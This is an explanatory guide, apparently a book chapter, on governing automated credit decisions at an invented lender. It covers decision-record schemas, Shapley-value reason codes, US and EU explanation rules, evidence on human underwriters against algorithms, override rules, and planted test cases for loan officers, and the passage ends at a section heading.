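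Decision records often have gaps between the model's score and the rules applied to it. In Solozobov's example, a payment gets a fraud score of 0.72, just under the review threshold of 0.75, and later turns out to be fraudulent. To work out whether the score or the threshold was wrong, an investigator needs both numbers, the rules applied and the reasons for the threshold. Different systems often log these in different formats and keep them for different periods. If the invented lender kept scores for 90 days and the gate's decisions for three years, most old refusals would have no score on record. The gate therefore assembles and stores the whole record before any contract or notice goes out.

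### The Decision Event Schema

Each lender currently has to design such a record for itself. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a common format, the Decision Event Schema, which has six groups of fields. Solozobov, an independent researcher, looked at more than 25 existing formats and found none that covered the model, the rules, the links between systems and the oversight of the decision in one record.

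| Group | What it holds | In Pavel's case |
|---|---|---|
| Decision context | What started the decision, and each input with its source and version | His application, income, debts and bureau file |
| Decision logic | The model and rules used, their results, and how the system combined them | Score 603, then the 35% rule |
| Decision boundary | Other systems that fed into the decision, and what happens if one of them fails | The identity and fraud checks, both set to hold the case on failure |
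| Quality indicators | Confidence, completeness and age of the inputs, and any alerts | All evidence present; income read the same day |
| Human override record | Whether a person changed the result, who it was and why | No override |
| Temporal metadata | Time, sequence number, retention period and a hash chain | 7 December 2026, record 212,406 |

A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from data. In a hash chain, each record contains the fingerprint of the one before it, so if someone alters Pavel's record in 2027, its fingerprint will no longer match the one stored in the next record. Later facts, such as the outcome of a complaint, go into a new record linked to the old one.

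The schema requires only ten fields: the schema version, an identifier, the type of decision, the type of logic, the result, whether there was an override, the time, the sequence number, the hash chain and the level of detail. At the lightest of the schema's three levels, those fields are enough for a case like Pavel's, so his record could amount to "credit decision, model and rules, refused, no override" with a time and a number. That record would pass validation without his income, the 35% rule, or the model and policy versions. A lender that adopts the schema for credit should use the full level.

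Even the full level does not record how a model turned the inputs into a score. Solozobov accepts this and says a lender needs a separate method to explain that step.

### When a record exists but doesn't answer the question

*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests how wrong people can be when they assume that a record is good enough because it exists. The benchmark has 64 artificial cases of decisions by AI agents, none of them about credit. It covers eight kinds of record, each in one complete version and seven damaged ones. For example, one damaged version lacks the policy, and another contains conflicting records of who acted. The test is whether the evidence establishes matters such as who acted, on whose authority and under which policy.

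A rule that accepts any case with a trace of the decision wrongly accepted 48 of the 64 cases, or 75%. A rule that checks for a record in a valid format did equally badly, and one that checks for a signed or chained ledger wrongly accepted 32.

These percentages don't describe how often real records fall short, because Solozobov built 56 of the 64 cases to be insufficient. His scoring method made no false acceptances, but neither did two stricter rules, one of which is just a checklist of four kinds of document. A rule that rejected everything would also have made none. When his method had to judge each property of the evidence separately, it was right 56% of the time. The labels come from rules he wrote, and the questions come from his own schema. The schema and the benchmark are proposals, mostly from one author, and neither paper reports a lender using them.

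Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, similarly argues that a reader with only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, see its limits, reproduce it or see why that is impossible, and challenge it. The record must also be true. Brandes made 164 faulty versions of three invented records, each with one defect. The validation software rejected every version that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record in which the claim, the rule, the scope, the limits and the route for a challenge were all empty. The records were artificial and Brandes also wrote the format, but the result follows from how such software works. It checks that a "reason" field is present, so it accepts an entry such as "n/a".

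Checking the record alone cannot show that it is true. If the gate recorded the 35% rule as the reason for a refusal that really came from a fraud flag, the record would still be complete and in a valid format, with an unbroken hash chain. The invented lender uses a more practical test. Each month, an officer who had no part in the decisions takes 20 old refusals and tries to explain them from the records alone.

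Brandes also insists that the lender determine its reasons when it makes the decision, a principle borrowed from administrative law. In 2020 the US Supreme Court limited review of an agency's action to the grounds the agency gave when it acted, and treated later ones as suspect. Lenders are not government agencies, but they face the same temptation to justify decisions afterwards. If the lender worked out Pavel's reasons only after he complained, using the 2028 model, it might give him a plausible explanation that did not match the actual decision.

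### How much to keep, and for how long

Neither storage nor writing speed is much of a constraint for a lender of this size. Solozobov estimates that a full record takes 5 to 20 kilobytes, so 10,000 applications a month need at most 200 megabytes. His slowest estimate for writing full records is about three a second, so a day's applications would take under three minutes. These estimates are extrapolated from other systems, not measured, but the conclusion would hold even if they were wrong by a factor of ten. The lighter levels are meant for systems that make thousands of decisions a second.

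Privacy is a stronger argument for keeping less. Pavel's bank transactions may reveal where he shops, whom he supports and when he was ill. Solozobov suggests storing personal inputs as hashes, so that a reviewer could confirm that a figure had not changed but could not read it. Hashing doesn't suit credit decisions, because a reviewer who can't see Pavel's income can't check the 37%. A plain hash also gives an income little protection, since anyone who has it can hash every amount from €0 to €10,000 and look for a match.

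Solozobov proposes encrypting data that a reviewer must be able to read, using a separate key for each person. To erase Pavel's data, the lender destroys his key. Nobody can then read his figures, but the chain of records stays intact.

Solozobov reports that the AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. A lender that kept them only that long would have none left to answer a complaint made after two years. But under the GDPR, a lender may not keep personal data longer than it needs. The hypothetical lender keeps the record of a refusal for three years, and the record of a loan until three years after repayment.

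The record holds only the bank transactions that produced a figure. For Pavel, these are his salary payments and rent, about a dozen lines out of several hundred. If the code overlooked a second salary, the record would omit it too, so the lender also keeps the full transactions for six months, the period in which most complaints arrive. Anyone who complains later about an overlooked payment has to supply the bank statement themselves, which is a drawback of keeping less.

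### When a rule caused the refusal

The lender can easily give Pavel its reasons because written rules produced them. The notice should tell him that his instalments would exceed 35% of his income and that he would be €134 short each month. If the lender gave only the first reason, he might apply again for a 48-month loan, pass the 35% rule and only then learn about the shortfall.

The notice should not mention his score, because his score was high enough to pass. If the software always printed the inputs that lowered the score most, the notice might list too many recently opened accounts as a reason. Those accounts could have lowered his score, but they were not why he was refused. According to FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), lenders distinguish reasons that come from fixed rules from reasons that come from a model. The record has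 to show which kind applied.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

When the score itself causes the refusal, the lender has to work out which inputs lowered it. For a boosted-tree model, the lender needs a rule for dividing the combined effects of several inputs among them. FinRegLab reports that lenders increasingly use Shapley values, often computed with SHAP, a free software library.

The idea comes from game theory, where it divides a joint gain among the players who produced it. Suppose a model deducts 8 points for a missed payment on a card the applicant rarely uses, 12 points for heavy card use without a missed payment, and 52 points for both together. An applicant with both has lost 52 points compared with someone who has neither. The method adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order:

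missed payment first: missed payment −8, heavy use −44

heavy use first: heavy use −12, missed payment −40

average: missed payment −24, heavy use −28

The two averages add up to −52, so the method accounts for the whole difference. It assigns half of the 32 points that arise only from the combination to each factor, which is a reasonable convention but only a convention. The method ranks heavy use as the main reason, although heavy use on its own lowers the score by only 12 points.

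For a model with n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = the average, over all orders, of v(S and i) − v(S)

where S is the set of inputs that come before i, and v(S) is the average score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have values from a comparison group. The values of all the inputs always sum to the applicant's score minus the comparison group's average score. Ten inputs already have 3.6 million possible orders, so software uses shortcuts. For XGBoost models, FinRegLab says, lenders often use a version of SHAP designed for trees, which research suggests is more accurate than the faster default.

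An earlier approach was to build a simpler model that imitated the scoring model, then explain the simpler one instead. FinRegLab rejects this for notices to applicants because the simpler model can't accurately measure how much each input mattered in the scoring model.

### The comparison group changes the answer

A Shapley value measures the applicant against somebody, and the lender has to choose whom. The effect is easiest to see in a linear model, where the calculation reduces to

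contribution = weight × (applicant's value − comparison group's average)

A hypothetical model predicts the log-odds of repayment from two inputs. Each percentage point of card limits in use lowers the log-odds by 0.04, and each year of credit history raises them by 0.1. Ines uses 70% of her limits and has three years of history.

| Comparison group | Average use of limits | Average history | Contribution of use | Contribution of history | Main reason |
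|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 60% | 9 years | −0.4 | −0.6 | Short history |
| Applicants just above the cut-off | 62% | 7 years | −0.32 | −0.4 | Short history |
| All approved applicants | 30% | 11 years | −1.6 | −0.8 | High card use |
| The best possible applicant | 0% | 25 years | −2.8 | −2.2 | High card use |

Ines and the model are the same in every row, and every contribution is correct. Her history is unusually short for an applicant, while her card use most distinguishes her from the people who got a loan.

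All four comparisons have some basis in US practice. Official guidance describes two, the average of all applicants and the average of those at or slightly above the passing score, and permits other methods that give substantially similar results. FinRegLab reports that many lenders compare with approved applicants, because the notice has to explain a refusal. These lenders have to change SHAP's usual setting, which takes a random sample from the data used to build the model. Some compare with everyone who applied. Others measure how far the applicant fell below the highest possible score, with the advantage that the reasons don't change when the lender moves its cut-off.

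The choice of comparison group matters little in a model with two inputs, because both reasons would fit on the notice. In a model with 200 inputs, it can change which four reasons the applicant sees. It also gives a lender room to cheat. If young applicants kept complaining about "short credit history", the lender could switch to a comparison group that moves that reason to fifth place and so off the notice, and each notice would still be defensible on its own.

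The invented lender compares refused applicants with approved ones. It fixed this comparison group before release, the validator agreed to it, and each record includes the group's version. Applicants just above the cut-off would arguably be a better comparison group, since they show what separates a refusal from a narrow approval, but there are only a few hundred of them a month, so their averages fluctuate.

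### Grouping inputs and choosing the words

Large models use many variables that record the same fact in different ways. FinRegLab gives the example of an applicant whose four largest Shapley values all concern payments over 30 or over 90 days late on bank cards and shop cards. If the lender listed them separately, they would fill all four places on the notice. Grouping them as "too many recent delinquencies on credit card accounts", with a combined value of 0.7, leaves three places for high use of credit limits (0.2), high unsecured balances (0.1) and a recent bankruptcy (0.1). The lender can add Shapley values because they keep their meaning when summed, which is not true of every explanation method.

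Grouping can also hide the specific reasons for a decision. If a lender put 60 inputs under "credit history", that reason would come first on almost every notice and give almost no applicants useful information. FinRegLab says correlation between two inputs is not enough to justify grouping them. Nearly every input should belong to only one reason, and the label has to describe what the model uses. Some lenders also avoid ratios such as debt to income because the debt figure comes from the credit bureau and the income figure from another source, so an applicant who sees only the ratio can't tell which source to dispute.

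A stated reason can also get the direction of an effect wrong. If a tree model treats both very high and very low card use as risky, "credit usage too high" would be false for an applicant who lost points because she hardly uses her card. A lender can force the model to treat higher use as riskier throughout, which makes it somewhat less accurate, or choose the wording according to the applicant's card use. If it varies the wording, it has to make sure each applicant gets the right version.

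### Testing whether the reasons are true

FinRegLab describes a test that a lender can run on its own model. The lender picks one of the reasons given to a refused applicant, replaces all the inputs behind it with those of a randomly chosen low-risk applicant, and computes the score again. If the reason was real, the score should improve and the reason should move down the list. In FinRegLab's example, late payments disappear from the notice after the swap and high use of credit limits moves to the top. The lender repeats the swap with many low-risk applicants, then does the same for reasons that were not listed. Replacing the inputs behind those reasons should improve the score by less.

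Swapping one group of inputs leaves related inputs in other groups unchanged, so the result may be an odd mixture of two people's data. FinRegLab concedes that the test doesn't provide a perfect standard of truth, but failing it is still a clear warning that a reason may be wrong.

FinRegLab had earlier worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford to compare explanation tools from seven companies with open-source methods. They applied the tools to credit-card models built on US bureau data from 2009 to 2017. They tested whether the inputs a tool identified were the ones that mattered by changing those inputs and comparing the effect with the effect of changing random or closely related inputs. They also checked whether applicants who were alike on the identified inputs received similar predictions.

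Some tools passed and others did not, and the gap between them was widest on complex models. Many tools based on SHAP did well, but some did badly, so a vendor's statement that its product "uses SHAP" is weak evidence that the product works. Even the good tools did not always identify the same four inputs. Their lists overlapped much more once the researchers grouped related inputs, which suggests that the tools differed partly in which of several similar late-payment inputs they picked. The companies whose tools were tested took part in the project, and JPMorgan Chase helped fund it. No tool was best at every task, so a lender has to test its own combination of model, tool and comparison group.

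### What the law requires a lender to explain

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the principal reasons. Regulation B requires those reasons to be specific and to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low or that she did not meet internal standards. According to FinRegLab, the lender may not leave out a principal reason, and it must include any factor that led to an automatic refusal, such as a recent bankruptcy. Guidance discourages giving more than four or five reasons.

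The lender need not explain how or why a factor mattered, or whether the applicant's figure was too high or too low. But it must disclose a factor even if the applicant would be puzzled by its connection with creditworthiness. Regulation B includes a list of sample reasons, such as "length of residence", but the lender should not choose the closest one if it wasn't the real reason. If the refusal relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to provide further information, which helps the applicant dispute an error.

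The CFPB applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. Circular 2022-03 stressed that lenders must validate the accuracy of their method for producing reasons, and suggested that this "may not be possible with less interpretable models". Circular 2023-03 warned lenders against misusing the sample reasons, and said specific reasons are particularly important when a model uses data from outside the application and the credit file. Circulars are guidance that the CFPB can withdraw without changing the regulation, so a lender should check that both are still in effect before citing them. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons doesn't depend on the circulars. FinRegLab described that duty in similar terms in April 2026.

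In the EU, the GDPR entitles a person subject to an automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) is the one for a lender's lawyers to read on how much such a person can demand. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. Brandes reports that the explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

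A short list of reason codes fits the US rule quite well, because the rule requires lenders to state which factors counted. The EU texts refer to the logic and the system's role, so four codes that do not explain the procedure may not satisfy them. The hypothetical lender therefore tells each refused applicant which data it used, that a model turned the data into an estimate of risk, what the cut-off was and which factors lowered the applicant's score most.

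### A true reason the applicant can't act on

Suppose nobody had noticed the wrong credit file, and the lender had refused Marta because of two missed payments that belonged to another woman. If the notice listed the two missed payments and the bureau that reported them, she would know at once that something was wrong, whereas "unsatisfactory credit history" would leave her guessing. The true reason would therefore help her even though it would give her nothing to improve, since nobody can undo a missed payment.

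Applicants also want advice, and lenders have a commercial interest in giving it, since people who understand a refusal complain less. FinRegLab warns that a lender can't leave out a principal reason just because the applicant is unable to change it. For example, a bankruptcy stays on a US credit report for several years, and a credit history lengthens only with time.

Ines's case shows how the two aims can diverge. Suppose she is 0.6 short of the cut-off. She could close the gap by cutting her card use from 70% to 55% (15 × 0.04) or by waiting six years. If the lender compares her with all applicants, the notice lists her short credit history first, although lower card use is the only practical remedy. A helpful employee might want to leave the history out, but the notice would then misstate why the lender refused her. If the bureau had lost ten years of her history, she would never find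 out.

Very precise reasons can also mislead. FinRegLab mentions a notice that lists late mortgage payments as the reason. An applicant may respond by paying the mortgage first and falling behind on other loans, which would hurt her score just as much. And because a model finds patterns rather than causes, Ines's score rises if she borrows from her sister to pay off her cards, even though she owes as much as before.

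The lender can meet both aims by separating the reasons from the advice. If the lender used this two-input model, Ines's notice would read as follows.

| Part of the notice | Text |
|---|---|
| Decision | We have refused your application for a loan of €6,000. A computer system made this decision. |
| Main reasons | You are using 70% of the credit limits on your cards. Your credit history is three years long. |
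| Source | Both figures come from your credit bureau file of 4 December 2026. If either is wrong, please tell the bureau and us. |
| What would have changed the result | With card use of 55% or less and everything else the same, you would have reached our minimum score that day. We may use different rules when you next apply. |
| Your rights | You can ask for a person to review this decision, and tell us anything you think we missed. |

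With a linear model, the system can calculate the 55% figure for card use with one division. With a tree model, the effect of lower card use depends on everything else in the applicant's file, so the system has to score her application again with card use at 55% before it prints the figure.

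## Referring cases to people and handling overrides

According to her notice, Ines can ask for a person to review the refusal. A review helps her only if the reviewer can get information the system didn't have and can change the result. The lender also sends 2,500 undecided cases a month to its credit officers, and it doesn't yet know whether they decide these cases better than the software would. The lender and all figures about it and its applicants are invented.

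### Three occasions for a review

An officer who reviews a referred case can stop a wrong decision before a contract or refusal goes out, but she sees only the cases that the rules select. When the old cut-off did not match the new model, the mismatch affected 1,500 people a month, and none of their cases reached an officer.

An applicant who asks for a review may know something that no rule would detect, such as that she has never missed a payment. But many people who are refused try another lender instead, so a low number of requests doesn't show that the refusals were right.

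The lender can also check a random sample of the decisions its system made alone. This comes too late to prevent a mistake, although the lender can reopen a refusal. Suppose officers check 100 of the 3,000 automatic refusals each month. If a fault has spoiled 3% of them, the chance that the sample contains at least one is

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ = 95%

If the fault affects only 0.5%, or 15 people a month, the chance falls to 39%. Sampling finds common faults well, but the lender depends largely on complaints from applicants to find rare ones.

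### The right to human intervention

Article 18(8) of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive gives consumers a right to human intervention if the assessment of their creditworthiness "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". This is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing. An applicant whose case went to an officer can also use the right if the officer saw an automated score. The text doesn't limit the right to refusals, so it seems to cover applicants who got a smaller loan than they asked for.

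The consumer can demand a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also state her own view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The reviewing officer therefore has to check whether the facts behind the score of 574 are right, as well as confirm that it is below the 580 cutoff.

The article sets no deadline for the review and does not require a different person from the one who first decided. The invented lender assigns a different officer and allows five working days. If 5% of the 3,000 people it refuses automatically each month ask for a review, and each review takes 45 minutes, the reviews will take about 112 hours a month, nearly the workload of one full-time officer.

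The right to a review doesn't guarantee a loan. Pavel would be €134 short every month, and the directive forbids lending to someone who is unlikely to repay, so an officer can't waive the shortfall out of sympathy. But she can check whether he has a second job that pays into another account.

Under Article 18(9), the lender must tell an applicant of a refusal without delay and, where relevant, refer him to a debt advice service. The lender therefore adds the address of such a service to notices like Pavel's. If the assessment was automated, the lender must also tell the applicant so, and explain his right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision.

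### Human oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act's duties on human oversight, due in December 2027, require more than the power to stop the system. Article 14 requires the developer to build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice faults, interpret its results, and disregard or reverse them. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A lender that builds its own model must meet both sets of duties.

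Neither article requires a person to approve each loan. A lender could comply with a few well-trained people who monitor the system and can intervene, if that is enough for the risks involved.

### What a reviewer needs

Jonas, a self-employed joiner, applies to borrow €7,000. He missed a card payment in October, his score is 571, and the system declines his application. He asks for a review and explains that a customer paid a €6,400 invoice seven weeks late.

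An officer who sees only the score and the refusal has no basis for disagreeing. To review Jonas's case, she also needs the invoice and the bank transactions, which show that the money arrived on 19 November and that he paid the card two days later. She needs about half an hour to read them and call him. She must be able to judge whether one late customer is bad luck or normal for his business, and she must know that the model treats every missed payment on a heavily used card as a serious warning. She also needs the authority to approve the loan and a manager who does not count each disagreement with the system as a mistake.

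If any of these is missing, the lender pays for a review that can't change the decision. After the SCHUFA judgment, the lender also might not be able to claim that a person made the decision.

### Human underwriters against a machine

Even a well-equipped reviewer may make worse decisions than the software. The largest direct comparison is *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021), which covers about 2 million applications to one of the ten biggest US car lenders and the 140,000 loans that resulted. The lender introduced automated underwriting in 2013, kept its human underwriters, and assigned each application at random to the software or a human underwriter.

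The human underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4%, and the machine's earned 2.7 percentage points more. The machine's loans were also less likely to default, by 1.6 percentage points, or 6.8%. But its interest rates were 0.44 percentage points higher, so part of the extra profit probably came from charging borrowers more.

Incentives explain some of the gap. The lender required a higher rate and a special exception for loans above 125% of the car's value. Its underwriters were competing with other lenders, and they could still win risky borrowers just below 125% by offering a low rate, so they made many such loans. Just below the limit, the machine's loans had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' after three years.

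The final version of *Rise of the Machines*, published in 2025, reports that people and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse on risky and complex ones. This calls into question the practice of sending hard cases to people and automating the easy ones. However, the experiment compared people against a machine and did not test people who review a machine's results.

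### Where discretion helped

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested something closer to an override. They worked with a credit information company whose model recommends how much credit suppliers should give their business customers. In December 2018, half of 428 suppliers, chosen at random, got a slider to raise or lower the recommended amount. The others could still depart from the recommendation to some extent, so the experiment compared more discretion with less.

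Over the next two months, late payments fell 13% more among the suppliers with the slider. Nearly all of this improvement came from private firms without social media accounts, which the model had little information about. The extra discretion made no measurable difference for other firms, and it made payment worse where many suppliers competed for the same customer. Suppliers with the slider also won more orders, so they may have knowingly accepted some risk in return for sales.

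Two months is a short time to judge credit, and the researchers did not register in advance which groups of borrowers they would compare. Costello also sits on the company's advisory board. The result concerns short-term business credit, so it is at best suggestive for consumer loans.

A small-business lender in China let software decide every application from 2021 to mid-2023, then gave the final decision back to officers, who interview each applicant online for about 30 minutes and record their reasons. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the profit on loans approved in 2024 with an estimate of the profit under the software's terms, and found that the officers increased profit on average.

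Loan officers added more when their notes contained facts that are hard to put in a database, such as support from the borrower's family or the reason for a lawsuit. They added less when they came from the same town as the borrower, had fallen behind colleagues in the number of loans approved, or were working at peak hours. The lender later began to judge officers on the quality of their loans as well, which reduced the harm from personal ties and targets but increased the harm from fatigue. The study was not a randomised experiment, and it covers only approved loans, so it can't measure how many good applicants officers turned away.

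These results are easier to reconcile with the car-loan experiment if we separate two kinds of hard case. Reviewers seem to help when the file lacks a fact that they could find out. They seem to do badly when the file is complete but its numbers interact in ways that a person can't weigh in her head.

### Disagreeing at the right time

A reviewer also has to know when to depart from the recommendation. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) had evaluators and an algorithm assess loan applications together, varying the amount of information and whether the algorithm's reasons were included. The joint decisions were better than those the evaluators or the algorithm made alone.

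In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explains that the algorithm was already very accurate and that evaluators improved decisions by making a small number of corrections. Frequent disagreement made decisions worse. Evaluators did best when they disagreed because the algorithm's output seemed inconsistent, for example when it recommended a refusal but highlighted mostly favourable factors. Seeing the algorithm's reasons hardly changed how often evaluators disagreed with it, but it made their corrections more accurate. They rejected fewer good applicants without approving significantly more bad ones.

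Explanations don't always help. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. An explanation may be useful only to someone who has other facts to compare it with. Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, report a similar result at an Asian microloan company, where evaluators improved when they had both a lot of information and the machine's explanations.

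Automation bias can also be mild. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) examines people who check debt cases that courts decide without hearing the debtor. When the AI's recommendation was wrong, reviewers who saw it tended to get the case right slightly less often than reviewers who worked without it. The small differences are reassuring, but reviewers are needed mainly for the cases the AI gets wrong.

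### Reviewers and biased recommendations

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). The 1,411 participants worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany. Between June and August 2023, each made 12 consecutive choices between two applicants for a loan or a job.

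One group of 460 participants decided without help. Another 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The participants followed both models equally. Without help, they had favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model, while the generic model led them to discriminate against women and Italians.

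Yet even when a model's advice clearly favored one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this behavior as algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Biased advice still influenced the participants even though they ignored a lot of good advice, so a lender can't conclude from frequent overrides that its officers would catch discrimination.

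The borrowers in this experiment were members of the public playing a game. Each received a small sum, which the researchers tripled, and then decided how much to send back. Repaying out of fairness differs from repaying under a contract, so the experiment is better evidence of how professionals treat recommendations than of how well they judge credit risk.

Reviewers can also introduce bias. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) examines systems that refer uncertain predictions to a person. If reviewers refuse applicants whom the model tentatively favours, members of protected groups may end up worse off than with the model alone. Approving applicants whom the model tentatively rejects could help those for whom it has little data. A few reviewers are good at recognising such cases, but nobody yet knows how to identify those reviewers in advance.

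### Which cases deserve a reviewer

Most of the lender's referrals have scores between 580 and 599, and its officers may add least to these decisions. A score near the cut-off doesn't mean that a fact is missing, and the officer usually reviews the same data the model used.

On average these 1,500 applicants have a PD of 7%, so about 105 would default. Without officers, the lender would approve them all, because they are below the break-even PD. The officers refuse 500. On an average loan of €8,000, each default they avoid saves €4,560, and each good borrower they turn away costs €480. If d of the 500 would have defaulted, the refusals pay when

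d × 4,560 > (500 − d) × 480

which requires d to be at least 48. At €40 a review, the officers also cost €60,000 a month, and covering that raises d to 60. They would have to find 60 of the 105 future defaulters in the third of applicants they refuse.

If the officers picked at random, they would find 35, and their refusals would lose the lender about €64,000 a month before the cost of their time. When the lender estimated the cost of the missing referrals, it assumed a PD of 7% for the loans the officers would have made. That is the average for the whole band, so the lender had unknowingly assumed that the officers choose no better than chance.

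The lender could find out by copying the car lender's design. With the board's permission, the system would approve a random half of the applications in the band for three months, officers would decide the other half, and the lender would compare the results. Defaults take a year or more to appear, so for an earlier indication the lender can have officers decide 300 old applications without seeing their known outcomes. This test covers only people who once got a loan, so it can't show how well officers would judge those the lender has always refused.

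The evidence favours having officers spend their time on cases where they can find out more. At the invented lender, these are applicants with short credit histories, irregular incomes or contradictory documents, and people like Jonas who ask for a review and provide new information.

### Thirty minutes a case

In 1,300 of the 2,500 monthly referrals, a single fact settles the matter, such as whether a payslip confirms an income, and one of the six officers can clear them in five or six minutes each. The other 1,200 need a full review of 30 minutes:

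1,200 × 0.5 = 600 hours

An officer has about 120 hours a month for cases, after meetings, training and leave, so these reviews occupy the other five.

Suppose a data outage raises the number of full reviews to 3,000. The same five officers then have

600 × 60 / 3,000 = 12 minutes

for each case. In 12 minutes an officer can read the recommendation and skim the credit file, but she probably can't call the applicant or wait for a document. She is left with the information the model already had, and it becomes tempting to agree with it. On paper, nothing has changed, since a person still decides every case.

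The lender therefore fixes the time per case and lets the queue grow. The 3,000 reviews take 1,500 hours, which requires 13 officers, so Ilse Brandt borrows eight from other departments. If she couldn't, 1,800 cases would be waiting at the end of the month, but the officers would have reviewed the rest properly.

### Rules for overrides

An override is a person's decision that departs from the system's result. It is upward if the officer approves someone the system would refuse, or offers more than the system would, and downward if she refuses someone the system would approve, or offers less.

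The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment asked for more guidance on when to override, and for feedback on whether their decisions were right. The invented lender first rules out unnecessary overrides. If the data is wrong, the officer corrects it and the system scores the applicant again. Loans that break a policy rule still go to the credit committee. An officer may override the score for the following reasons.

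| Reason | Direction | Evidence the officer attaches | Second approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A past problem had a cause that has ended | Upward | Documents showing the cause and the recovery, such as Jonas's invoice and card payment | Senior officer |
| A reliable fact is outside the model's data | Upward | The document itself, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job | Senior officer if the loan exceeds €10,000 |
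| The applicant's income is about to fall | Downward | A notice of dismissal, or her own written statement | Senior officer |
| Any other reason | Either | A written explanation | Senior officer; the head of credit policy reads all of these each month |

"She seemed unreliable" is not a sufficient reason for an override. Downward overrides also need a second approval, because a wrong refusal has no consequences for the officer and normally goes unnoticed. The lender assigns cases to officers at random, as the Chinese lender does, and an officer who knows the applicant must pass the case on.

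The lender counts overrides that refuse a loan separately from overrides that grant one. In an ordinary month, officers refuse 500 of the 1,500 applicants in the band and reverse 30 of the 150 refusals that applicants contest. The combined override rate is 32%. If officers refuse 20 more applicants and reverse 20 fewer refusals the next month, the combined rate is still 32%, but 40 more people go without a loan.

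The lender can use loan outcomes to check officers' judgement only on upward overrides, and it needs the randomised test for downward ones. After a year it has 360 loans from upward overrides. If the model's average PD for these borrowers was 14% and only 8% default, the officers had information that the model lacked. The lender can't rank individual officers this way because, with about 72 loans each, one may have three defaults and another nine by luck alone.

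Overrides can also reveal faults in the model. If 12 of the 30 upward overrides cite wages from a second job, the lender should change the code that reads the bank transactions, so that other applicants with two jobs don't have to ask for a review.

### Planted test cases

An officer who agrees with 95% of recommendations may be checking every case or accepting the recommendations without opening the files. The lender can find out by adding invented cases with known right answers to the queue. One might contain missed payments that belong to another person with the same name, and another might list a rent of zero for someone whose bank transactions show €900 a month going to a landlord.

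The lender makes the recommendation wrong in half of the planted cases, because if only 2 of 20 were wrong, an officer who always agreed would score 90%. For each officer, it records the share of wrong recommendations she caught and the share of right ones she overturned. Both figures are 0% for an officer who always agrees and 100% for one who rejects every recommendation.

Ten planted cases with wrong recommendations are enough to judge roughly how well an officer catches errors. An officer who normally catches 80% of errors has about a 3% chance of catching five or fewer, while one who normally catches 30% has a 95% chance. The lender tells officers that the tests exist and spreads the cases over a quarter so that they are hard to recognise. The gate blocks any contract or notice for a planted case.

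These cases test whether officers notice errors visible in the file. They can't show whether an officer judges Jonas's prospects well, because nobody knows the right answer in advance.

While the AI Act was still a proposal, the German economic research institute ZEW (2023) argued that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm. The invented lender's officers catch 8 of 10 planted errors in ordinary weeks, but they caught 4 during a trial with 12 minutes per case. The board now treats any case reviewed in less than 20 minutes as unreviewed, unless a single fact settled it.

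## Testing the controls before release

The lender plants errors in its officers' queue to see whether they catch them. Its software also needs to be tested with planted errors, preferably before it decides any applications. Suppose the lender wants to replace version 4 of its scoring model with version 5. The board's authorization covers version 4, so the system may not decide any application alone with version 5 until the board signs a new table. Even then, Ilse Brandt can refuse the release. The lender and all figures about it are invented.

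She needs the results of both validation and control tests. Validation independently checks that a model is sound and performs as intended for its use. A control test checks that a safeguard, such as an amount limit or a missing-data stop, works when triggered.

### A sound model and a broken limit

Version 5 passes validation easily. Its probabilities of default (PDs) match what past borrowers did, and it ranks them better than version 4. But while installing it, an engineer changes the policy code to pass loan amounts to the gate in thousands of euros. When an applicant asks for €14,000, the gate compares 14 with its limit of 10,000 and sends the contract.

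The validator has no reason to notice a fault in the gate, because she works from past loans, the model's inputs and repayment records, none of which pass through it. The gate, in turn, can't detect wrong probabilities of default, so the lender needs both model validation and gate testing.

Every model is wrong about many individual borrowers, so a validator judges it by averages over thousands of loans. An amount limit, however, has one right answer for each application, so a single wrong contract shows that it is broken. Past data is also of little use for testing safeguards that are rarely triggered. The lender has tens of thousands of repaid loans on file, but perhaps no case in which the record database failed halfway through a decision.

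### How the validator examines version 5

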